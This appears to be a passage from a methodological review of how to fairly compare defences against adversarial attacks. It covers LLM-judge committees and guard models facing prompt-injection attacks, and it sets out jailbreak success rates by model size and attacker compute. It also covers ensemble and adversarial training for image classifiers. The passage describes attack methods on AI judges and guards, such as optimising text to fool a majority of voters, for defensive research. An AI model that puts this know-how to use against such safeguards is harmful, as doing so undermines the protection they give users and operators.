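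The table has no row for seven copies of one model. Calling Gemma-3-4B seven times would have changed nothing, because the open models ran at temperature zero, which makes a model give the same answer to the same input. The nearest control is the single-architecture committee, which the mixed committee of three beat by 7.1 to 9.2 points across the four attacks that Maloyan and Namiot tried. They conclude that mixing architectures helps, but without the members' names, the mixed committee may simply have had stronger members.

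Gemma-3-27B is a useful control for size because it has nearly as many parameters as seven Gemma-3-4Bs. It was 9.2 points more resistant than Gemma-3-4B to the plain instruction but only 1.5 points more resistant to ASA, a difference within sampling error. Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than both, resisted ASA better than either. In these tests, model family mattered more than size. It is still unknown whether one model as large as the whole committee would have done better. If the committee included GPT-4 or Claude-3-Opus, outsiders cannot calculate its total size, because the developers have not published the parameter counts.

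### Why the jury theorem does not explain the result

The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. Suppose that an odd number k of judges vote, that each is right with probability r, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$P(k,r)=\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,r^{i}(1-r)^{k-i}$$

As the committee grows, this probability approaches 1 if r is above 0.5 and 0 if r is below 0.5. In the second case, a larger committee is more likely to be wrong.

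Maloyan estimates r as one minus the success rate of ASA. This gives 0.57 for Claude-3-Opus, 0.54 for GPT-4, 0.42 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.26 for Gemma-3-4B, so only the two proprietary models meet the condition. By the formula, ASA would succeed 92% of the time against seven independent judges as weak as Gemma-3-4B, compared with 74% against one. Independence is also doubtful, because models trained on overlapping data share biases. The estimate of r is rough too, since an attack can change a verdict that was already wrong. Maloyan therefore states that the theorem does not cover the committee's result.

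The thesis suggests instead that models with different architectures make different errors, so a majority vote can correct them. But even if the errors were fully independent, the attack would still fool a majority of seven judges as robust as Claude-3-Opus 35% of the time. To lower that to 19.3%, the attack's success rate against each judge would have to fall from 42.9% to about 35%.

This could have happened if the attacker optimised the text against one member and the others then received the same text. Attack texts that ASA optimised on one open model worked on proprietary models 35.2% of the time and on other open models 58.3% of the time. Maloyan's explanation also refers to an attack tailored to one model. An attacker who could query the whole committee would search for a text that fools a majority of its members, and might succeed much more often than 19.3% of the time. The important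 test is an attack on the committee's combined verdict, as it is for image committees.

The voting rule may have helped the largest committee as well. A decision required at least 60% agreement. Two votes out of three or three out of five meet this threshold, but four out of seven (57%) do not. If the researchers counted an undecided case as a failed attack, the attacker needed five of the seven votes. In that case, seven independent members could each have fallen for the attack 48% of the time and still produced the reported rate.

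### The ratio of gain to cost

Maloyan weighs the benefit of a defence against its drawbacks with a single ratio:

$$\mathrm{RUT}=\frac{\Delta\text{Robustness}}{\Delta\text{Utility}+\Delta\text{Cost}+\epsilon}$$

ΔRobustness is the fall in attack success, ΔUtility is the loss of quality on ordinary tasks, ΔCost is the added cost, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the committee of seven, the thesis uses ΔRobustness = 0.55, ΔUtility = 0.02 and ΔCost = 0.08, which gives about 5.5. ΔCost here is the increase in waiting time when all seven models run in parallel.

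The thesis notes that total computation still grows about sevenfold. If the six extra model calls count as a cost of 6, the ratio becomes 0.55 / 6.02, or about 0.09. This recalculated figure does not appear in the thesis, and it is not on the same scale as 5.5 because a cost of 6 breaks the thesis's rule that every term must lie between 0 and 1. It does show how much the result depends on what counts as cost.

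The best committee size can also depend on whether the ratio is calculated per extra call or by waiting time. If the loss of utility is 0.02 at every size, the ratio per extra call is 0.17 for three members, 0.12 for five and 0.09 for seven. If waiting time is used instead and stays at 0.08, the order reverses, and the ratios are about 3.4, 4.7 and 5.5. A service with spare computing power and impatient users could reasonably choose seven judges, while one that pays for every call might choose three. Both should also calculate the gain over the best single judge they could use. With Claude-3-Opus as the baseline, the seven-member ratio falls from 5.5 to about 2.4.

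Viasat, a communications company, uses a committee of GPT-4, Claude-3-Opus and Llama 3 to protect a system that ranks recommendations. According to the thesis, waiting time rose by no more than 15% compared with a single model, and attack success fell by 42 points in internal tests. The result for waiting time is useful evidence, but the reduction in attacks is harder to interpret without each model's attack success rate on the same data.

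### Guard models and their overhead

Guards and filters can add much less processing time than extra judges. Maloyan timed two of them on a 13-billion-parameter model that took 310 milliseconds per request. A filter that flags text with unusual word patterns added 42 milliseconds, and a content-moderation model added 28. Together they increased processing time by 23%. Their share of the total shrinks for longer inputs, because the main model's processing time grows faster than theirs.

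The thesis ranks committees well above filters, listing attack success rates of 19.3% for seven judges and 42.1% for three filters combined. But Maloyan and Namiot define the 42.1% as an evasion rate, the share of attacks that the filters failed to detect. An undetected attack still has to fool the judge. If detection and success are independent, the filters would reduce ASA's success to about 31% on Gemma-3-4B (0.421 × 0.738) and 18% on Claude-3-Opus (0.421 × 0.429). On this rough calculation, Claude-3-Opus behind the three filters does about as well as the committee of seven. Independence may not hold, since the texts that escape detection could be more or less persuasive than the rest, but testing the combination directly would take little compute.

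*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) evaluates guards for public-service chatbots in Singapore. The test set contained 159 attacks and 770 harmless requests, many of them chosen because they resemble attacks. Le, Goh and Tang compared small specialised classifiers with general-purpose language models instructed to work out the user's intent and then question their own first verdict.

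| Guard | Relative time per request | Attacks caught (%) | Share of alarms that were real attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 1 | 15.7 | 40.3 |
| ProtectAI | 1 | 39.6 | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 13 | 73.6 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 38 | 86.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 51 | 91.8 | 79.8 |

The relative times are approximate because they depend on the hardware and service behind each model as well as on the model itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which the Singapore service uses, caught more than five times as many attacks as PromptGuard but took 38 times as long. Gemini 3 Flash caught eight more attacks than Flash-Lite, but with only 159 attacks in the test, that difference could be due to chance. These comparisons change the model as well as the instructions, so they can't show how much the instructions contribute. Measuring that would require running the same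 model with a plain request for a yes or no.

Le and colleagues also combined several judges by taking a weighted average of their scores. Some pairs did slightly better than one judge, but performance often got worse as they added more. In Maloyan's results, by contrast, every increase in committee size helped, possibly because the attacks had different targets. Le and colleagues generated theirs against the chatbots, so no particular judge had been targeted whose errors the others could correct. For the same reason, the detection rates in the table may not hold against an attacker who searches for ways past the guard.

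### Model size and the attacker's computation

The effect of size is easier to isolate within one model family. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests. They chose this family because its alignment training is the same at every size. They also counted the arithmetic operations an attack needs, because a fixed number of attempts doesn't account for how much computation each attempt takes.

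The tests used three kinds of attack. The first follows the model's gradients and tries 128 candidate changes at every step. In the second, another language model rewrites the request after each refusal. The third applies ready-made templates. The success rates in the table are for ten steps. The computation figure is the average number of operations used by the time half the requests had succeeded.

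| | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack: success (%) | 99 | 81 | 73 |
| Computation (trillions of operations) | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Rewriting attack: success (%) | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Computation | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Template attack: success (%) | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| Computation | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

Increasing model size gave strong protection against the gradient attack, which requires a lot of computation, but little against attacks that require less. From the smallest model to the largest, the gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation and its success rate fell by 26 points. The template attack needed 2.8 times as much, and its success rate fell by only five points. An attacker who could choose between them would use the templates, so the larger model is not much safer in practice.

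Each step of the gradient attack runs the target model more than a hundred times, and each run takes more computation on a larger model. Part of the 20-fold increase in computation therefore comes from the model's size, and the number of steps increases less than 20-fold.

Training made more difference than size against the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested four versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, taken from successive stages of its training. The template attack always succeeded on the base model. Its success rate fell to 50% after the first fine-tuning stage, which used example conversations, but rose to 90% by the end of training. All four versions have the same architecture and size, so the 40-point rise must come from the later training.

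In another matched pair, extra safety training of Qwen3-4B lowered the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised the gradient attack's from 36% to 67%. The safety training had used attacks in ordinary language, whereas the gradient attack produces strings unlike anything in that training. With only one of the two attacks, the defence would have looked like either a clear success or a clear failure, depending on which was used.

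According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, earlier work, including a 2025 study by Howe and colleagues, found that size alone does not consistently improve robustness, while more computation for the attacker predictably raises attack success. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviews published trends and lists one study that found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another study found that larger models need fewer examples in the prompt before a jailbreak works.

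Canale asks a different question: how much computation does it take to make a larger model equally safe? The study fits the power law

$$B(N)=a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where N is model size and B is the computation needed to reach a fixed safety target. Canale registered the analysis plan in advance and applied it to public data on the adversarial training of text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The computation needed to bring attack success under 10% grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much defensive training, or between 2.6 and 6 times over the whole interval.

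Because the exponent is below 1, a developer whose training budget grows in proportion to model size could devote a shrinking share of it to this defence. But the result covers only one kind of attack resistance in classifiers, and the training recipe varied with size. Canale makes no claim about current leading models. Also, if the total burden is a sum of several power laws, the fastest-growing term eventually dominates, so a fit on small models underestimates the exponent for large ones.

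These results suggest two ways to compare a small and a large defended model. One is to give both the same amount of defensive training, but the larger model may then miss the safety target only because it needed more. The other is to train both to the same safety target and compare how much defensive training each needed, which is more useful to a developer choosing between them.

### More computation for each answer

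A model can also spend extra computation while it answers, for example by reasoning longer. In earlier work, Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped against many text attacks but much less against altered images. Attack images made for a different system fooled o1-v, a reasoning model that accepts pictures, 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time with the most reasoning reported.

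McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra computation helps only if the model can still follow instructions on attacked inputs, and that this ability depends on its earlier training. They tested three models that answer questions about images: LLaVA, which had no adversarial training; FARE, which had some; and Delta2, which had much more. Each image contained text meant to hijack the description, and PGD altered the pixels by up to 16/255 to strengthen the effect. The defence was an instruction to ignore any text in the image.

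The attacker's loss is higher when the model is less likely to produce the attacker's text. For Delta2, the instruction raised the loss after 300 attack steps from 12.4 to 21.1. For FARE, it made almost no difference (7.0 against 7.2). The instruction made LLaVA easier to attack. It lowered the loss after 100 steps from 6.4 to 2.9, and the attack had succeeded by step 300. These figures are averages of only two runs, but the difference between Delta2 and the other two models is large.

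In a further experiment, McDonald and colleagues kept the main model fixed. InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, gained little robustness from longer reasoning. After they adversarially trained only its vision encoder, which processes the images, longer reasoning improved robustness significantly. Two reasoning budgets can therefore look equally good on an undefended model and clearly different on a defended one of the same size. When the researchers weakened the attack by reducing the allowed change to the image, extra computation began to help the less robust models too.

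## The case for matching, its objections and how to design a comparison

The case for matching is the same for image classifiers and language models, and it rests on a short argument:

1. Researchers can credit a difference between two systems to the method only if nothing else that affects the result differs.
2. Size, number of members and architecture change robust accuracy by amounts as large as many reported gains.
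3. An unmatched comparison therefore does not show that the method works.

The second premise is empirical. Under one recipe, going from ResNet-18 to WRN-70-16 adds about seven points, while rival methods on the same network often differ by one. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps, weight averaging and use of generated images. A statistical model given only these settings predicted the robust accuracy of held-out networks quite well. The most useful predictors were generated images, the loss and the number of parameters. A paper that introduces a new loss on a larger network with more data therefore changes all three at once.

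The first premise is too strict. Two training runs always differ in something, if only the random seed, and a difference that favours the baseline doesn't weaken a win over it. The premise needs to exclude only differences, other than the method itself, that could have produced the gain. The conclusion is also limited, because a method with an unmatched comparison may still work, even though its developers haven't shown that it does.

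### Users who want the best system

A leaderboard is enough for someone who only has to choose a finished system. The argument above doesn't apply to them, because they don't need to know how much of the system's performance comes from the method. Matching matters when someone wants to reuse the method. For example, a team whose device can only run a WRN-28-10 needs to know how much of the reported improvement would remain on that network.

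Buyers also have limited budgets. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the popular robustness benchmarks don't account for training compute, although the top entries are often very large networks from industrial laboratories. They fitted a power law to the best robust accuracy at each level of training compute and found an exponent of 0.01. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Their networks were trained on at most a million generated images, so the exponent may be too low for larger datasets.

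### Capacity without a single measure

In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) call comparing capacity across architectures an open research problem, and they consider parameter count the most misleading of the usual measures. Their clearest example is a vision transformer that can cut images into patches of different sizes. Widening the patches from 8 to 64 pixels increases its parameter count from 86.5 million to 95.3 million but reduces the operations it needs per image from 78.54 billion to 0.93 billion. A comparison matched on parameters could therefore leave an 84-fold difference in operations per image.

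Matching computation can also make a comparison unfair. Dehghani and colleagues describe a study that shrank its baseline language model to 20 million parameters so that it needed no more computation than a new model with 425 million. A baseline that small may lose simply because it has too few parameters.

This is a serious problem for comparisons between different designs, but not for the rule Bui and colleagues followed, because committees with equal numbers of identical members match on all these measures. If the designs have to differ, researchers can match the quantity their question is about and report the others. *The Efficiency Misnomer* recommends showing several matched set-ups when no single one is clearly fair. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) recommends plotting accuracy against several measures of resource use, because different measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

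### Methods that need a particular architecture or size

Some defences can't run on the baseline's network, but the baseline can usually run on theirs, and that comparison is just as well matched. If the defence is itself a new architecture, the two may have no network in common, in which case the best researchers can do is give them equal budgets.

A defence may also help only at large sizes. Failure on a small network is then weak evidence against it, since very small networks can fail to learn anything under adversarial training. But its developers still need a baseline of the same large size, and they can't assume that gains grow with scale. In a neighbouring field, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that gains shrank with scale. It compared eleven optimisers, the rules that update a model's weights, on language models with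 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best new optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one, on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

### Settings that suit one method

A shared architecture or shared training settings can favour the method whose developers tuned it under those conditions. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, a newer optimiser, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any common value would handicap at least one of them. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many new optimisers had advertised.

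The answer is to fix the architecture and tune each method separately, with the same amount of searching. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) makes this part of its rules. Each entry must account for the tuning it needs, which rewards methods that are easy to tune. The benchmark also randomises some test problems so that nobody can tune for them in advance.

Equal tuning has already changed how the methods in one family of defences compare. Certified training trains a network so that software can prove that no allowed perturbation changes its answer, and certified accuracy is the share of images with a correct and proven answer. Papers on these methods often reuse published figures for competing methods because rerunning them takes a lot of computation. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods on one architecture, fixed errors in the code and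 tuned all of them.

The oldest of these methods, interval bound propagation (IBP), gained a lot from this treatment. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the best newer method led IBP by 0.47 points in the published figures and by 0.13 after the reruns. At the smaller limit of 2/255, the lead fell from 10.39 points to 8.42, so the newer methods still help there. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in many classes, CROWN-IBP trailed the later TAPS by 2.89 points in the published figures but led it by 0.56 after the reruns.

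Equal tuning can't make a comparison fair if the architecture was developed alongside one of the methods. The natural check is to repeat the comparison on a second architecture, as Mao and colleagues did for part of theirs.

### Methods that make extra members useful

An ensemble method might be valuable because it makes additional members worth having. Comparing it with a plain ensemble at one size would understate that benefit. The benefit is measurable, though, as the difference between two gains:

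$$\big[R_{\text{new}}(3)-R_{\text{new}}(2)\big]-\big[R_{\text{plain}}(3)-R_{\text{plain}}(2)\big]$$

Bui and colleagues claim that adding a third ensemble member improves their method by about three points and its rivals by one. Their PGD results show the following gains.

| Points gained from a third member | ADV-EN | ADP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
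| CIFAR-10, CNN | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, CNN | 3.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The claim holds for ResNet-20 and, by a smaller margin, for the CNN on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ADP gained more from its third member than the new method did. Readers can see this only because the paper reports every method at both sizes, so the objection supports making more matched comparisons.

### Three designs

The replies to these objections lead to three different designs.

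| Design | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and number of members | Does the method add robustness on this network? | Whether it does so at other sizes, and whether one larger network would do better |
| Same total budget | What is the best use of this many parameters, or this much computation? | Which part of the winning system helped |
| Curves over several sizes | How does the gain change with size, and does the order ever reverse? | What happens beyond the sizes tested |

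The first design needs the least compute and gives the clearest evidence about a method. The second suits ensembles; *Strength in Numbers* uses it to compare a pair of networks with one widened network. Curves need the most compute, but they can prevent a mistake that neither of the other designs would reveal.

Suppose defence A has a robust accuracy of 50% on a network of 10 million parameters and gains one percentage point each time the network doubles. Defence B starts at 47% and gains two points per doubling.

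| Robust accuracy (%) | 20 million parameters | 80 million | 320 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 51 | 53 | 55 |
| Defence B | 49 | 53 | 57 |

A paper that tests only the smallest network will report that A wins by two points, and one that tests only the largest will report that B does. Both comparisons are perfectly matched and both results are right. Now suppose that B's developers compare their largest network with A's smallest and announce a gain of six points. There are two ways to split it:

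$$57-51 = (57-55)+(55-51) = (49-51)+(57-49)$$

In the first split, the method adds two points and size adds four. In the second, the method subtracts two points and size adds eight. When the curves have different slopes, no single number describes what B adds.

Which defence scores higher can also depend on whether the horizontal axis shows network size or training computation. Suppose B needs twice as much training computation as A for a network of the same size. At 160 million parameters, B scores 55% and A scores 54%. But the computation that trains A at this size would train B only at 80 million parameters, where B scores 53%, so A scores higher when training computation is equal.

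Curves cross in real experiments too. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimiser when the training data were modest for the size of the model, but that two others overtook it when there were eight times as much. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar crossing between defences as the perturbation grows. Its regularised network was more robust than one trained against 40-step PGD when the relative perturbation was at most 0.012, but less robust from 0.014 upwards. At 0.150, PGD training led by 15.70 points. Both networks classified more than 99.4% of unaltered images correctly, so the crossing could not be predicted from their ordinary accuracy.

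*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) argues on similar grounds that tests with fixed compute on a few model sizes support only limited conclusions, because more compute for the attacker or the defender could drastically change the attack success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot risk against the attacker's total computation instead of reporting one success rate. Even such a curve can hide variation, since the computation needed for a successful attack on a single model differed by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm.

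Matching models on one quantity can force another to vary. Canale plotted attack success against the computation used for defence for several sizes of text classifier. It cut the number of training rounds from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest so that every size used a similar amount of computation. The training attack also grew from 8 to 64 search steps over those rounds, so the increase happened in far fewer stages for the largest model. A difference in attack success between sizes could partly reflect this training schedule.

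### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues have produced the most developed set of curves for image defences. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings of very different quality, and each network saw nearly every image only once. They then fitted the loss under attack to the formula

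$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss from limited network size, and the second is the loss from limited data. E′ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the images. The fitted exponents are α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, so doubling N or D cuts the corresponding term by about 15%.

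The formula also shows how to divide a training budget. Because the training cost is proportional to N × D, a network twice as large can see only half as many images on a fixed budget. The loss is lowest when a small increase in N would lower the first term exactly as much as the loss of images would raise the second:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\,\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

Because the exponents are almost equal, the best network size N and the best dataset size D both grow roughly with the square root of the budget. With a hundred times the computation, the network and the dataset should each be about ten times as large. With poor images, the balance shifts towards larger networks. In a separate fit to the training curves, the best network size grew as the budget to the power 0.73 for the worst images and 0.56 for a good set.

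All their versions of the law implied that the previous best network, the WRN-70-16 by Wang, Pang and colleagues, was too large for its training budget. If that network's training is treated as 100 million images, the two reducible terms, with the fitted values for the best images, sum to 0.172 at its 267 million parameters. For the same number of operations, the sum is 0.167 at 79 million parameters and 0.178 at 20 million. The optimum is around 90 million.

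Bartoldson and colleagues then tested the prediction and matched the previous best robustness with 20% fewer training operations. In the same test, the much smaller WRN-82-8 described earlier beat the WRN-70-16 by 0.90 points at equal training compute. A developer whose priority is to reduce the compute used per prediction can choose an even smaller network. Halving the network from its optimal size requires only about 10% more training compute to reach the same predicted loss.

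The 0.90-point gain is informative about budgets but doesn't isolate the effect of size. The smaller network trained on at least 150 million different images from three generators, while the larger one trained on 50 million, and the operation counts exclude image generation. The curves also cover only one defence, TRADES with a fixed penalty weight of 5, so they can't rank two defences, but they can serve as a baseline. A researcher could train a new defence at any size and budget within the range and check whether it beats the TRADES curve at that point. A full comparison would need a second set of curves, and the first took more than 200 training runs.

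According to the law, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer show their original class, so three of them examined the 2,629 images that had fooled their best network. With help from GPT-4's answers, they judged 727 to be invalid. Some looked like a different animal, even though the attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. No defence should be expected to classify the invalid images correctly, and the gaps between good defences will tend to shrink as networks approach the ceiling.

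### GRAPE at matched inference compute

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) shows how much one well-chosen control can change the interpretation of a result. The method starts adversarial training with a narrow network and widens it as training proceeds. Each of the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 begins with a quarter of its usual internal width. At regular intervals, the method estimates how many independent dimensions each block's output uses on attacked images, divides that by the block's current width and widens the block with the highest ratio. The new connections start at zero, so widening a block barely changes the network's outputs at first. GRAPE also adds a stabilising term from earlier defences, which smooths the loss around vulnerable images.

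The comparison keeps the number of operations per prediction almost equal. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at the 8/255 limit, with operations and parameters relative to a standard ResNet-18.

| | Operations | Parameters | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 51.70 |
| Guided widening only | 0.996 | 0.748 | 53.28 |
| Stabilising term only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 56.05 |
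| Stabilising term, blocks widened in a fixed order | 1.000 | 1.000 | 56.52 |
| GRAPE | 1.009 | 0.786 | 56.94 |

The headline gain is 5.24 points with 21% fewer parameters. Adding the stabilising term to an ordinary fixed network gives 4.35 of those points, widening the blocks in a fixed order adds 0.47, and choosing which block to widen adds another 0.42. Ye and colleagues treat the fixed-order version as their clearest evidence that gradual widening matters, because it ends with the same architecture as the ordinary network and scores 4.82 points more. But 4.35 of those 4.82 points come from the stabilising term, which the ordinary network lacks.

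Gains of half a point are within the usual sampling error on 10,000 images, and the paper gives one figure per method. Widening may do more on its own, since it added 1.58 points without the stabilising term. The saving in parameters is well supported, but nobody trained GRAPE's final, uneven network from the start, so the saving could come entirely from the network's shape rather than its gradual growth. Matching operations per prediction does not match training compute, and Ye and colleagues did not test the networks with AutoAttack.

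### Rows to report

The most informative row in GRAPE's results table was an ordinary network with one ingredient added. The equivalent for an ensemble defence is a plain ensemble, but the comparison still needs a single network of the same total size and repeated runs.

Repeated runs matter most when the gain is small. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as is typical of the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, the difference between two methods run three times each has a standard error of about 0.24 points. A half-point gain is then barely distinguishable from chance. A group that can't run every row on a large network will learn more from running the complete set on a smaller one, then testing just the plain ensemble and the new method at the larger size to check whether the gain holds. Every row needs its own tuning and a suitable attack.

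| Row | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Single baseline network, retrained with the new recipe | That better data, longer training or better settings explain the gain over published scores |
| Plain ensemble with the same number and type of members, trained jointly or separately, whichever is better | That extra members explain the gain |
| Wider single network with the same total parameters | That one larger network would use the parameters equally well |
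| New method, with and without each added part | That a borrowed or minor ingredient does most of the work |
| Several random seeds for every row above | That a lucky training run explains the gain |
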